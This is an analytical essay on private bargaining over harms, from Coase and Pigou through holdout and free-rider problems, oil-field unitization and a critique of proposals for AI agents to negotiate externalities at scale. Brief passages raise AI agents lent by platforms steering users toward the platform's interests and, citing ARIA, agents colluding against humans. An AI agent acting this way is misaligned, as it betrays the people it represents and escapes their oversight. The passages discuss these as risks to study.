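# The limits of private bargaining over catastrophic and non-marketable harms

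## Private bargaining over harm, and the proposal to automate it

An externality is a cost or benefit that an activity imposes on people who did not agree to it. The textbook case is factory smoke that dirties the washing next door. Other examples are the noise of a late party and the risk a chemical plant poses to people downwind. The factory pays for its coal and labour but not for the damage to the washing, so it makes more smoke than it would if it bore the whole cost. Economists and lawyers have long disagreed about who should correct this. Many want the state to charge for the harm or forbid it. Others reply that the people concerned can often settle the matter by a private deal. This is called Coasean bargaining, after the economist Ronald Coase, who set out the idea around 1960.

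Such deals are uncommon, largely because they cost so much to arrange. Several writers now expect AI agents to remove that obstacle. An AI agent is an AI system that acts with some autonomy for a person or firm, its principal. If millions of these agents could negotiate over smoke and noise at almost no cost, private deals might replace a good deal of regulation. Whether that would work depends on why deals fail now. For some harms, including the largest, the cost of negotiating may never have been the main obstacle.

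### Pigou's tax and Coase's reply

The case for a public remedy owes most to Arthur Cecil Pigou, whose book *The Economics of Welfare* shaped how economists treated the subject for decades. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) listed the remedies that economists had drawn from Pigou's analysis: making a factory owner liable for the damage his factory causes, taxing him by an amount equal to that damage, or keeping factories out of residential districts.

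Coase thought that these remedies rested on a mistaken view of the problem. People ask how to restrain a factory that harms its neighbours, but restraining it harms the factory, its workers and its customers, so somebody has to choose which harm to allow. *Resolving Disputes* (2023), the Fraser Institute's introduction to Coase's work, gives the example of a river used by a paper mill, a water treatment plant and kayakers. Each use interferes with another, and for Coase the problem was to avoid the more serious harm. His argument compares costs and does not settle who is to blame, so it gives no reason to abandon the belief that poisoning a neighbour wrongs him regardless of the costs.

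Suppose a rancher's herd strays onto a farmer's land, and the third steer destroys three tons of crops worth $1 a ton. If the rancher is liable for the damage, he must pay $3 in compensation for the third steer. If he is not liable, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to do without it, so he forgoes $3 by keeping it. Either way, the third steer costs him $3, and he keeps it only if the extra meat is worth more than that plus his other costs.

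Coase also objected to the tax, and he set out the objection again more fully in *The Firm, the Market, and the Law* (1988). Suppose a factory's smoke does $100 of damage a year. Faced with a tax of $100, the owner fits a smoke-prevention device for $90. If the people nearby could have avoided the damage for $40, the tax has led to $90 of spending where $40 would have been enough. The economist William Baumol had answered that a properly chosen tax, levied on the factory alone, gives the right result. Coase accepted the logic but denied that anyone could apply it. The tax would have to equal everything the smoke cost other people, which includes what residents spent on protecting themselves where that was cheaper than the damage, plus whatever damage remained. An official setting the tax would have to ask every resident, and everyone who might move in, what they would do under many different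 patterns of smoke. Most would not know, and those who did would have no incentive to tell the official. Baumol conceded that nobody knew how to calculate the taxes.

If a bargain happens, the two sides need to know only what the harm is worth to them, whereas a tax requires an official who knows what the harm is worth.

### A factory and its neighbours

Suppose a factory saves 60 a year by emitting smoke instead of running cleaner. The smoke costs the neighbours 100 a year in laundry, doctors' bills and spoiled afternoons, so the net loss is 40 a year.

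A bargain has to start from an entitlement, the legal right that one side holds beforehand. If the neighbours have a right to clean air, the factory would pay up to 60 for permission to emit smoke, but the neighbours would want at least 100, so they make no deal and the air stays clean. If the factory instead has the right to emit, the neighbours would pay up to 100 to stop the smoke and the factory would accept anything above 60. They might settle at 80, which leaves each side 20 better off than if the smoke had continued, and the air is again clean. The entitlement determines who would pay whom, but not whether the factory emits smoke.

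Next, suppose the deal itself costs 50, because someone has to find the households, call the meetings, pay a lawyer and check the chimney afterwards. If the neighbours hold the right, no deal is needed, so this cost doesn't arise. If the factory holds it, a deal would create 40 but cost 50, which isn't worthwhile however the two sides split the bill. The smoke continues, and together they are 40 worse off than if the neighbours held the right.

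| Starting entitlement | Bargaining is free | Bargaining costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours have a right to clean air | No deal; clean air | No deal; clean air |
| Factory has a right to emit | Neighbours pay between 60 and 100; clean air | No deal; smoke continues, at a joint loss of 40 |

The law should not always side with the neighbours. Suppose the numbers are swapped, so that smoke is worth 100 to the factory and costs the neighbours only 60. If the neighbours have a right to clean air, the factory would want to buy permission to pollute, but the deal would again create 40 and cost 50, so a valuable activity stops. When bargaining is costly, the initial entitlement tends to stick, so it matters a great deal whether the legislature or the court chose well.

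### What the theorem assumes

The economist George Stigler named the free-bargaining result the Coase theorem. As Coase put it, if market transactions cost nothing, the parties will reach the arrangement that maximises the value of production, whoever held the right to begin with. He stated explicitly that someone must first define the rights, since people cannot trade what nobody clearly owns. He also described the transaction costs that the theorem assumes are zero. A party to a deal has to find out whom to deal with, tell them it wants to deal and on what terms, negotiate, draw up a contract, and check afterwards that the other side keeps to it.

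The theorem also depends on less visible conditions. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, a law-review article that became a standard framework for these questions, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) noted that the theorem holds only if "no transaction costs" is read very broadly, to include perfect knowledge and the absence of any impediment to negotiating, even the cost of excluding free riders. They added that this reading makes the theorem a tautology, because the definition removes everything that could stop people from trading until no further trade can help anyone without hurting someone else.

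The parties must also agree on how to share the gain. In the factory example, any price between 60 and 100 will do, and Paul Samuelson objected that the two sides may quarrel over the price and fail to reach a deal, even if talking is free. Coase granted that nobody can rule this out, but replied that buyers and sellers of houses, machinery and labour face the same indeterminacy every day and usually reach agreement, and that people who could never compromise would seldom have an income. This is a fair point about ordinary trade, but it is weaker for harms, because a house-buyer who finds the seller impossible can look at another house, while the factory's neighbours have only one factory to deal with. Coase saw no reason why bargaining over smoke should be more indeterminate than bargaining over a house, though he also noted that competition from substitutes usually narrows the range of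 prices.

The outcome can also depend on wealth. The example put the neighbours' loss at 100 whether they were paying or being paid. But if they are poor, the least they would take to put up with the smoke (their willingness to accept) might be 100, while the most they would give to avoid it (their willingness to pay) is only 50, because that is all they can spare. The entitlement then decides the outcome even when bargaining is free. If the neighbours have a right to clean air, they refuse the factory's 60 and the smoke stops. If they don't, they cannot raise the 60 that the factory wants, and the smoke continues. Calabresi and Melamed made the general point with two neighbours, one who likes noise and one who likes silence. Whoever receives the right becomes richer, which can change the amount of noise they agree on. Coase disagreed, arguing that where people know the law in advance, rents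 and land prices already reflect it and contracts can provide for a change in it, so nobody ends up richer or poorer. He allowed an exception for rights that nobody had previously recognised, though he expected the effect to be negligible apart from upheavals on the scale of the abolition of slavery. The exception is relevant to any scheme that would create new tradable rights.

None of this embarrassed Coase, because he never offered the frictionless world as a description of the real one. He complained that people called it a Coasian world when it was the world of modern economic theory, which he had hoped to persuade his colleagues to leave. Their mistake was partly understandable, because his 1960 article doesn't introduce the costs of bargaining until its sixth section. According to *Understanding the Problem of Social Cost*, economists focused on the first four sections, which take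 up seven and a half of the article's forty-four pages and mostly assume that bargaining is free. The fifth section, about as long as those four together, still makes that assumption.

There Coase compared bargaining with three alternatives. First, one firm could buy all the affected land and replace the bargains with a manager's decision. But smoke can affect a vast number of people in many occupations, and he thought that even a single firm might find the administration too expensive. Second, the government could act as a kind of super-firm, able to order what others must buy. Coase distrusted this option. He described government administration as fallible, open to political pressure and free of competitors, and he expected its general rules to be applied to cases they did not fit. Yet he wrote that regulation could improve matters, and that this was particularly likely when many people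 suffer the harm and private dealing is therefore costly. The third alternative was to do nothing, which he thought was often best. He believed that economists overrated regulation, but admitted that only detailed study of how firms, markets and governments handle particular harms could show how far regulation should extend.

Coase thought private bargaining was least likely to work in cases such as large-scale pollution. His reason was the cost of bargaining, so it might no longer apply if that cost fell far enough.

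### Three ways to protect an entitlement

Giving someone a right does not determine what others may do about it. Calabresi and Melamed distinguished three kinds of protection for rights, and their terms are used throughout the subject.

A *property rule* lets others take an entitlement only with the holder's consent, at a price the holder accepts. Most Coasean bargains assume a property rule. If one protects the neighbours' clean air, the factory must buy their permission to pollute, and they may refuse for any reason.

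Under a *liability rule*, others may take or destroy the entitlement without the holder's consent if they pay damages set by a court or another public body. The holder receives only that amount, even if he would have wanted more.

An *inalienability rule* forbids the sale even between a willing buyer and a willing seller. Calabresi and Melamed expected a society to use it for goods it considers essential regardless of what individuals want. They also noted that more than one rule can apply to the same good: a family can sell its house, the government can take the house for a road if it pays compensation, and the law will not recognise a sale the owner made while drunk.

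The liability rule is appealing because it works without negotiation. *Rethinking Legal Rights* (1986) describes how it allows the party who values an entitlement more to take it and pay, which copies the result of a bargain that would have been too expensive to strike. Suppose a different factory's smoke is worth 130 to the factory and still costs the neighbours 100. A deal would create a gain of 30 but cost 50 to negotiate, so a property rule in the neighbours' favour blocks smoke that is worth more than the damage. A liability rule lets the factory smoke and pay 100, which is an improvement as long as going to court costs less than 30. However, the outcome now depends on the court's estimate of the damage. The original factory's smoke is worth only 60, so it stops emitting smoke if the court awards the full 100. If the court guesses 40, the factory smokes, pays, and leaves the neighbours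 60 short.

### Enforcing a deal and imposing a limit

The three rules also show how much a supposedly private arrangement depends on public power. Without a public decision about who is entitled to what, the stronger party wins. In Calabresi and Melamed's example, Taney owns a cabbage patch, and Marshall, who is bigger, will take a cabbage unless the state intervenes. Property depends on that intervention, and so does a rule that leaves an accident victim to bear his own loss. Under such a rule, the state has in effect granted the injurer freedom from liability, and it will stop the victim's friends from collecting compensation by force.

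The parties also need the state to enforce their bargain after they agree to it. Suppose the neighbours pay the factory 80 not to run its furnaces, and it runs them anyway. If no court can make the factory stop or return the money, the neighbours can foresee this loss and will not pay in the first place.

This is state enforcement in the sense of public compulsion that upholds rights and contracts. It differs from compulsion that imposes limits or charges on people who never agreed to them. A city that bans coal fires, a zoning board that keeps factories out of a district and a treasury that taxes emissions all act without asking the consent of the factory or of neighbours who work there and would prefer to have the smoke and the wages. Liability rules mostly belong to this second kind, since the victim did not agree to lose the entitlement and a court set the price.

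Confusing the state's role in enforcing contracts with its role in imposing limits and charges makes arguments about private bargaining sound more radical or more modest than they are. The claim that deals can replace regulation is about imposed limits and charges. It assumes that courts and police will enforce contracts, so pointing out that bargains need a state does not refute it. The useful question is which harms call for imposed limits as well as enforceable contracts.

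### Krier's proposal

*Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay by Seb Krier that the Cosmos Institute had published by late October 2025, makes the fullest case for automated bargaining. Krier leads the Frontier Policy Development team at Google DeepMind and wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He accepts the standard explanation for regulation, that people affected by a harm cannot easily find one another, state their terms and secure a deal. Societies therefore rely on planners, who issue blunt rules and lack the local knowledge needed for good decisions. He claims that advanced AI removes these obstacles to bargaining.

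The scheme is built on personal agents, each of which Krier describes as a fiduciary extension of its user. Over time, an agent learns, for example, that its user tolerates loud music on Saturday but not on Sunday, or would pay slightly more for clean electricity at certain hours. It then uses these preferences to bargain with millions of other agents.

In Krier's main example, the agent of a family whose child has asthma broadcasts a high price for diesel fumes on their street. A delivery truck's agent then decides whether to pay this "clean air fee" to the family and its neighbours or take another route. If a woman in labour needs the fastest road to the hospital, the agents drop the price to zero or below. Automated escrow, which holds the money until both sides have performed, and reputation systems handle most enforcement. Krier would apply the same approach to London's low-traffic schemes,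 so that taxis now shut out by a blanket rule could pay a fee to cut through.

Krier imagines a factory that proposes to raise its emissions near 10,000 residents. Today the residents would struggle to organise, and a polluter might choose their district for that reason. With agents, they would band together at once and name one collective price. Krier suggests remedies for residents who hold out for absurd sums. He does not want money to decide everything, so for questions such as a neighbourhood's character, agents would switch to a democratic mode in which each person's vote counts equally, regardless of wealth.

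Krier proposes to bring the bargaining cost in the factory example down from 50 towards zero, though any cost below 40 would make the deal worthwhile. If the cost fell further, people could also bargain over the many small harms that nobody now bothers to negotiate, where the gain might be a few pence. The proposal covers every item on Coase's list of what a transaction requires, from discovering the other party to inspecting performance. It is a serious idea for ordinary local nuisances among identifiable people, and Coase's doubts about bargaining in large groups do not refute it, because they concerned the costs that Krier expects to fall.

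Even in this favourable case, bargaining does not settle who holds the right at the start or who creates it. The truck's agent pays the family only if the family has a right to fume-free air. If the truck has a right to use the street, the family must pay instead, and a poor family with a sick child may be unable to. Krier calls the initial allocation a constitutional choice. He acknowledges that wealth affects the result and that people demand more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it. He would start from the rights that centuries of case law have established and leave changes to democratic politics. But a tradable claim against each passing truck looks like one of the newly recognised rights for which Coase made his exception, and somebody has to create it by a decision that is not itself a bargain.

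The other difficulty is that regulators also benefit when information is easier to gather. Coase rejected the ideal tax because no official could collect the information residents had. If agents hold detailed, current records of what smoke costs each household, a tax authority could in principle use them, and Krier expects agents to give governments much more precise feedback about the effects of policy. Residents may still have reasons to mislead an official or a factory. Krier mostly compares automated bargaining with today's planning board, but the fair comparison, and the one Coase's method calls for, is with automated regulation.

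### The exception for catastrophe

Krier acknowledges that his scheme has limits, and critics who raise bioterrorism are repeating a point he makes himself. He says that a person who intends to release a pathogen is "not a market participant to be bargained with" and that the agent system can do little to stop such a person. He considers protection against violence the state's first job. He also leaves the state in charge of the courts that hold a trucking company to its promised fee, and he rejects libertarian and anarchist proposals to do without government.

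He then goes beyond malice and considers that technology might produce what he calls a "recipe for ruin", such as an easy route to nuclear weapons or a simple method for making a devastating pathogen, with which a single actor could threaten civilisation. He writes that the scheme is designed to price trade-offs and cannot price this threat, so the state must set absolute boundaries on what agents may do, such as prohibiting actions that create a risk of man-made pandemics. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, this is close to an inalienability rule, since no payment buys permission. He includes the same boundary in his account of whom an agent should obey. An agent follows its user's wishes only within the provider's terms of service, which apply only within the law, so it may not help its user obtain materials for a bioweapon, however loyal it is otherwise.

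Krier thus wants a leaner state that guarantees a framework and keeps certain acts off the market. He leaves open how broad that exception is. His clearest cases combine an enormous harm with a hostile or reckless individual, but many dangerous activities involve no such person. A company that runs a risky process for profit, under a lawful contract with willing customers, resembles the factory more than the bioterrorist, yet the worst it could do may be just as impossible to price. Krier's wording about unpriceable risks would cover such a company, but his examples do not show where pricing should stop and prohibition begin. He also does not discuss in any depth the harms that fall short of catastrophe but are still hard to price. He does acknowledge that a government can break its own promises because no one stands above it to enforce them, and he hopes that transparency will make breaking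 them more politically damaging.

### Cheaper deals and their side effects

Economists who share the premise have drawn more guarded conclusions. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues agree that AI agents could do the work that makes up transaction costs (learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts, monitoring compliance) at very low marginal cost. They also argue that agents make some market designs practical for the first time. Some matching systems, for example, require each participant to rank more options than any human would, but an agent could produce the ranking from a few paragraphs of description.

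The chapter deals mainly with shopping, hiring and housing, and only secondarily with pollution, but its reservations also apply to bargaining over harm. An agent has to know what its principal wants, but the principal may be unable to state it fully, or the agent may misread what he states. According to the chapter, this problem is likely to grow with the number of things that matter. Selling a house is fairly simple because the seller cares mainly about price and speed, while buying one involves commuting, schools, safety, light and many other considerations. Working out what a household would accept for living with smoke seems closer to the buyer's problem, since it involves health, sleep, the children and the value of the home, and the household may never have thought about any of these in terms of money.

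Low transaction costs also produce harms of their own. When AI makes a tailored job application nearly effortless, applicants send them in bulk, and employers have more to screen and find it harder to choose. Each applicant acts sensibly, but together they congest the market, which is an externality that agents impose on one another. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond by reintroducing costs, even though the technology was supposed to remove them. They cite a service that lets websites charge AI agents for each visit as an example of Pigou's logic. They also warn that firms may disguise their prices to prevent comparison, and that one person may pose as many, which is known as a Sybil attack. A coalition of 10,000 residents who each collect a payment would be an attractive target for such an attack.

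Another worry is whether the agent is loyal to its user. The chapter distinguishes between an agent that users bring with them and one that a platform lends them, as a bowling alley lends shoes. The lent agent may work better on its home platform, but it may also steer users towards what benefits the platform. A resident who relied on an agent from the polluter's side would bargain at a disadvantage. The chapter leaves the overall effect of agents on welfare open as an empirical question.

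ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, runs *Scaling Trust*, a programme of nearly £50 million to build the technology that automated deals would need. In the second version of the programme's founding thesis, dated 9 February, Obadia (2026) says that AI is collapsing "Coasean transaction costs" and describes a future in which agents faithfully represent their users as they mobilise, negotiate and verify for them. The programme's centrepiece is a competition site in Britain where agents are to run autonomous organisations in a small economy, trading, making payments and selling real products.

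In its thesis, ARIA is optimistic about the goal but fairly frank about how far away it is. The first version, which lists Krier's essay and the chapter by Shahidi and colleagues among its sources, divided the problem into alignment (the agent wants what its user wants), intelligence, and coordination with parties who have other aims and private information. ARIA chose to work on coordination and left most of the other two to the wider industry. It used a four-step scale to rate an agent's ability to reason about security, and placed present systems on the lowest step, as assistants to a human operator. It also considered agent identity, ways to bind agents to their promises, and regulation important, but did not expect to fund them. A truck's agent that pays a clean air fee has to know that the resident is real, and the resident has to trust that the payment will arrive, so the scheme cannot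 go far until someone supplies those pieces. One danger ARIA listed was that agents skilled in cryptography might collude against humans.

### What free negotiation would leave

All these writers blame the cost of dealing, and they are right about the factory with a bargaining cost of 50. Whether their diagnosis extends to other harms depends partly on how "transaction cost" is defined. Calabresi and Melamed said the theorem requires a broad sense, in which the term covers anything that prevents a beneficial deal. Under that definition, eliminating transaction costs solves every problem by stipulation, and no technology can be credited with the result. AI agents can lower transaction costs in a narrower sense, the cost of finding the parties, negotiating a deal and enforcing it, but a deal can still fail when those costs are zero.

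With small changes to the factory example, the bargain that Coase described does not take place even if negotiating costs nothing. The factory might be worth 50 while its smoke carries a chance of doing damage in the millions, so that it could not pay what it owed. One of the neighbours might refuse any sum for the life of a child. Most of the victims might be people who are not yet born and have no agent to send. Other cases are harder to classify, such as a resident who holds out for a larger share. Better software may be able to manage this, but the resident may also be doing what any clever negotiator would do with a veto, in which case a cleverer agent will do it better. The case for leaving a harm to private deals therefore depends on whether the deal fails because negotiating is expensive or would still fail if negotiating were free, which has to be determined separately for each kind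 of harm.

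## Holdouts and free riders

A deal between a factory and one neighbour needs two signatures. With ten neighbours, it may need all ten to sign or only enough of them to cover the cost, and it fails differently in each case. If all ten must sign, any of them can become a holdout, who withholds consent to get a larger share. Free riders are a problem when the deal can go ahead without everyone, because a neighbour can then leave others to pay for a benefit from which nobody can exclude him.

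In the factory example, changing who holds the entitlement replaces one problem with the other. If every neighbour has a right to clean air, the factory must buy permission from all of them, and any one of them can hold out. If the factory has a right to emit, the neighbours must raise the money to stop it, and any one of them can free-ride.

### Ten owners and one project

Suppose a developer's project is worth 100 to him before he pays for land, and it needs ten plots. Each owner values her plot at 8, so the owners together give up 80 and the deal creates a surplus of 20. At a price of 9 each, the developer pays 90 and everyone is better off.

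Now suppose he buys the plots one at a time and has already paid nine owners 9 each, a total of 81 that he cannot recover. If the nine plots are useless without the tenth, he would pay up to 100 for the last one. If he and its owner split the difference between 8 and 100, she gets 54, and he has paid 135 for a project worth 100. A developer who expects this will not buy the first plot.

The buyer can avoid being stuck with nine useless plots by making every purchase conditional on all ten owners signing. But an owner still does best by settling last. Once nine owners have agreed to 9 each, 19 is left, and the tenth can ask for nearly all of it. Every owner therefore has a reason to wait. If they instead name their prices all at once and each asks for only 11, the total of 110 exceeds the 100 available and the project fails.

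Some refusals are honest. If an owner really values her plot at 30, the owners' total comes to 102 and the project should not go ahead. Others can't tell her from a holdout because they can't see what the plot is worth to her.

### Ten victims and one bill

To illustrate the free-rider problem, suppose ten people breathe a factory's smoke and each values clean air at 15. The factory has the right to emit and would stop for 100. Clean air is worth 150 to the group, so paying the factory to stop creates a gain of 50. If all ten share the bill, each pays 10 and gains 5. But seven people are enough to cover the bill, because clean air is worth 105 to them together. Each of the seven would pay about 14.3 and gain 0.7, while the other three would pay nothing and gain 15 each.

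Dixit and Olson (2000), in *Does voluntary participation undermine the Coase Theorem?*, built their argument on this kind of situation. They granted that agreements can be enforced at no cost, but thought that earlier writers had overlooked part of what "voluntary" means. Before anyone bargains, each person decides whether to take part at all, and only those who take part then strike an efficient deal among themselves. In the smoke example, one person's gain depends on how many of the other nine join:

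| Others who join | Gain from joining | Gain from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 7 | 2.5 | 15 |
| 8 | 3.9 | 15 |
| 9 | 5 | 15 |

A person gains by joining only when exactly six others join, because the deal then fails without him. An outcome is an equilibrium if nobody gains by changing only his own choice. In the efficient equilibria, exactly seven of the ten people join, the smoke stops and the other three free ride. There are 120 ways to pick the seven, and everyone prefers the ones that leave him out. There are also bad equilibria in which five or fewer join and the smoke continues, because one more person joining would not be enough for the deal to succeed.

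If nothing marks out which seven should join, it is natural to look for an equilibrium in which all ten people behave alike. There are two: either nobody joins, or each person joins with a probability of about 11 percent. In the second, seven or more join roughly once in 44,000 tries. Dixit and Olson likewise found outcomes in their model ranging from extremely inefficient to fully efficient.

They also found that even very small transaction costs destroy the efficient equilibrium. If attending the meeting costs each person 1, the seven stay at home because each would gain only 0.7 from going, and a gain of more than 40 is lost. Larger groups are more fragile. The surplus of the smallest group that can afford the bill is always less than the value one member places on the good, because otherwise the group could do without that member. If paying for clean air takes 7,000 people who each value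 it at £15, each gains less than a quarter of a penny by joining. AI agents could make the cost of joining very low, but in a large group it would have to be almost zero.

The model assumes that people decide once, separately, and care only about their own gain, whereas real neighbours talk beforehand and remember who didn't pay. They might draw lots to decide which three don't have to pay. But nobody has to take part in the draw or honour it, so talking helps only if people feel bound by what they said.

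Being able to exclude people does not always solve this either. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, kept Dixit and Olson's definition of voluntary participation but studied club goods, which are shared goods that people can be kept out of, such as a private park. They gave examples in which the only equilibrium is inefficient, even with clear property rights and no transaction costs. Some people do better by staying away while the others build the park, then negotiating for entry.

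### Groups of students

People in laboratories do much better than this theory suggests. The best-known experiments are by the economist Elizabeth Hoffman and the lawyer Matthew Spitzer. In their basic design, two students received a chart of numbers, each with a payment for student A and one for student B. A coin flip made one of them the "controller", who could choose any number without the other's agreement. In one version, A's best choice paid A $11 and B nothing, and B's best choice paid B $12 and A nothing. Another number paid A $4 and B $10, the largest total. The students could talk and sign a form promising to share the money. In this version, 23 of 24 pairs chose the number with the largest total.

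Hoffman and Spitzer (1986), in *Experimental Tests of the Coase Theorem with Large Bargaining Groups*, extended the design to groups of three, four, ten and twenty. According to McAdams's (1998) literature review, 93 percent of the 445 group decisions were efficient. The figure was 98 percent for groups of ten and twenty, and still 91 percent when members could see only their own payments. Hoffman and Spitzer concluded that the law should presume people will bargain to efficient outcomes in many neighbourhood disputes, such as those over dog kennels and funeral parlours.

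That is impressive evidence that a dozen or so people in a room can find a joint gain, but much weaker evidence that they would meet in the first place. The experimenters had recruited the students, paid them and invited them to bargain, which removes the stage at which Dixit and Olson's victims choose not to take part. McAdams similarly objected that a kennel's neighbour may never think of offering money, and that gathering a large group may be the main obstacle. He added that pretending to have no interest in a meeting is itself a way of bargaining hard.

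The students were also generous. In Hoffman and Spitzer's first study, from 1982, more than half of the bargains split the money to within a dollar of equal, even though the controller could have demanded more. In a similar experiment by Harrison and McKee, the share of such splits fell from 9 of 15 to 1 of 9 when the gain available from a deal rose from $1 to $2. The samples and sums are tiny, but the results suggest that people may press an advantage harder when it is worth more.

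Groups in the 1982 study did worst when control was shared. In one condition, three students could see only their own payments, and two of them controlled the outcome jointly, with the lower of their two numbers deciding it. Only 9 of 15 groups reached the efficient result. *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* reports an experiment that compared majority rule with unanimity in small and large groups. First proposals failed more often under unanimity and in larger groups, and the delay was costly. This result fits the holdout story better than Hoffman and Spitzer's 98 percent does. The outcome seems to depend largely on whether each member has a veto and whether waiting might improve his share.

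Groups can also fail to settle because every proposed division leaves some members able to do better by breaking away together. Suppose three parties can gain 100 together and any two can gain 80 without the third. If they split the 100 equally, any two of them hold about 67 and would do better to leave and share 80. Under every other split, at least one pair could also gain by leaving. Economists call the set of divisions that no subgroup can improve on the core, and in this example the core is empty. *Experimental Tests of Core Theory and the Coase Theorem* found that whether a core exists substantially affects bargaining. More negotiation does not solve the problem, since it gives the parties more chances to break a tentative deal.

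### Oil fields

Oil companies have faced both problems with far more money at stake. In the United States, many firms may hold leases over one underground reservoir, and the oil belongs to whoever pumps it up, so each firm drills quickly to drain its neighbours' share. This wastes money on wells and releases the pressure that pushes oil to the surface, leaving much of it trapped for good. The remedy is unitization, a contract under which one firm runs the whole field and all the leaseholders share the revenue. In the 1940s, the trade press estimated that unitizing one common type of field early would recover two to five times as much oil as unrestrained drilling.

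Firms nevertheless often failed to agree. In *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation*, Libecap and Wiggins (1985) compared three sets of rules between 1948 and 1975. Texas required unanimous consent. Oklahoma let firms with 63 percent of a field's acreage compel the rest to join. On federal land, which made up most of Wyoming, a majority could form a unit. The government also encouraged firms there to sign during exploration, before anyone knew where the oil lay. By 1975, fieldwide units produced 20 percent of the oil in Texas, 38 percent in Oklahoma and 82 percent in Wyoming.

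Fields differ in size and age, so the raw percentages could mislead. After adjusting for both, Libecap and Wiggins estimated that in 1975 Oklahoma's rules raised its share about 14 percentage points above that of Texas, and Wyoming's rules raised its share about 59 points above. They thought that timing explained most of Wyoming's success. Before drilling, nobody knows which leases are best, so everyone can accept a division by acreage. On older federal fields, where drilling had come before negotiation, talks broke down much as they did in Texas.

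Partial agreements could be costly. On the Slaughter field in west Texas, firms failed to agree on a single unit and formed 28 separate ones. To stop oil from drifting across the boundaries, they drilled 427 water injection wells that were not needed for production, at about $360,000 each.

Small firms with a few productive leases were the most likely to refuse. A small firm's delay mostly harms others, while a large firm with leases across the field bears much of the damage from its own delay. But Libecap and Wiggins blamed failure mainly on disagreement about what each lease was worth, so it would be wrong to treat every refusal as a ploy. In a sample of 261 Oklahoma fields, 134 became units without full approval, and the law provided no way to distinguish holdouts in the minority from firms with honest objections. Smith and Libecap (2001) warned in *Regulatory Remedies to the Common Pool*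 that where a field contains both oil and gas, compulsion can force a "solution" that harms some owners.

The firms that resisted unitization contracts also opposed laws that would have weakened their bargaining position. Texas, where they had the most political influence, kept its unanimity rule.

### The sale of Cheshire

One mass deal over pollution did succeed. In 2002, American Electric Power agreed to pay about $20 million to buy out Cheshire, Ohio, a village of some 220 people beside the company's coal-fired Gavin power plant. Clouds of sulphuric acid mist from the plant had been drifting over the houses. The residents who sold gave up their right to sue over the pollution, and most of them left.

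By the logic of the ten plots, some household should have wrecked the deal by holding out to be last. Nobody did, probably in part because no household had a real veto. The plant was already running and kept running with a few houses still occupied, so a resident who refused kept her house and her claim but did not block her neighbours' sale. The single buyer also had a strong interest in avoiding lawsuits, and the sellers were few and knew one another. Cheshire is therefore good evidence that dozens of households can settle with a polluter when each sale is worth something to the buyer without the others, but it is poor evidence about projects that need everyone's consent. The agreement also paid people to move away from the smoke instead of reducing it, and it covered only the village.

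### Contracts that bind only if enough people sign

An assurance contract is the standard private answer to free riding. Each person pledges a sum and pays only if the pledges reach a stated total, so nobody risks paying for a clean-up that never happens. In the smoke example, the organiser needs 100 and asks each of the ten victims for 10. If the other nine have pledged, the tenth cannot ride free, because 90 is not enough. He is 5 better off, after paying his 10, than he would be if the clean-up did not happen.

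Bagnoli and McKee (1991) tested this kind of rule in the laboratory, and their results supported the prediction that groups would reach efficient outcomes. All the members knew the threshold and everyone's income and valuation, so they could work out a reasonable contribution for each person, but neighbours rarely know that much. Even with full information, failure remains an equilibrium, because if the others' pledges come to less than 85, no one would find it worth making up the rest.

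The contract also depends on the offer being final. Suppose one victim refuses and the deal lapses. The other nine could still pay 11.1 each and gain 3.9, so they have good reason to draw up a new contract without him. If he expects that, he refuses the first one. Dixit and Olson's participants do worse than Bagnoli and McKee's because, in Dixit and Olson's model, those who join go on to make the best deal still available. Easy negotiation can therefore do harm. When a second contract takes months to arrange, "all ten or nothing" is a believable threat, but agents that can draft one in a second will find it hard to convince anyone that the first offer was the last. They would need some way to bind themselves not to renegotiate. At the end of the 1997 version of their paper, Dixit and Olson turned to a form of coercion.

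### Krier's bargaining club

To address holdouts, Krier suggests that homeowners facing a developer pool their agents in a voluntary "bargaining club". Each member privately enters the lowest payment she would accept, and the software turns these figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the developer accepts, it pays every member the same clearing price. Krier claims that members then do best by answering honestly, because an inflated figure does not raise a member's own payment and may prevent the deal.

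This is wrong when the developer needs all ten plots. A common price has to satisfy the most demanding member, so it must equal the highest figure entered. If all ten owners honestly enter 8, the club asks for 80, the developer accepts, and the owners gain nothing. If one owner enters 10 instead, the club asks for 100. The developer can still accept, and every owner, including the one who lied, then gains 2.

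She may not know that the project is worth 100. Suppose she thinks any value between 80 and 120 is equally likely. If she raises the price to *p*, her expected gain is the extra money times the chance that the developer accepts, or (*p* − 8) × (120 − 10*p*) ÷ 40. This is largest at a price of 10, which gives her an extra 2 half the time. She would get nothing extra by being honest.

The club is still much better than separate bargaining. If the ten owners had the same beliefs but each set her own price, each would ask for about 11.6, and the developer would accept the total of 116 only 9 percent of the time. With the club, he accepts 50 percent of the time. The common price makes the difference because a member who raises it by 1 raises the total by 10, which reduces her own chance of selling more than a separate increase of 1 would. With honest reports, however, all of these deals would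 have gone through.

If the software instead added up the minimums and divided the total equally, a member of a group of ten who padded her figure by 10 would still receive 1 more, so the temptation to pad would remain. Equal division would also violate the participation constraint, the condition that nobody is worse off by joining. If nine owners would accept 8 each and the tenth needs 18, the club asks for 90 and pays each owner 9, so the tenth loses half of what her plot is worth to her.

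Krier's claim would be correct if the developer did not need every plot. Suppose he needs any seven of the ten, buys from the seven owners with the lowest figures and pays each of them the eighth-lowest figure. None of the seven can raise her own payment by overstating her figure, because an owner outside the deal sets the price, so each owner does best by being honest. This ordinary competition among sellers works for parking spaces and perhaps for delivery routes, but not for smoke that reaches all ten houses, because the factory cannot buy permission from the seven households with the lowest figures and leave the air over the other three clean.

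Voluntary membership also allows an owner to hold out. If nine owners form a club and ask for 9 each, the tenth can stay outside and ask for up to 19. Membership would have to be compulsory to prevent this, much as Oklahoma's rule compels the owners of the last 37 percent of a field to join.

### A tax on declared values

Krier proposes two further penalties for people who name absurd prices. One would reduce the voting weight of those who do it repeatedly. The other is a fee modelled on an idea of the economist Arnold Harberger, in which an owner regularly pays a percentage of whatever value she claims. An owner who values her house at $10 million in order to block a development would have to pay tax on $10 million.

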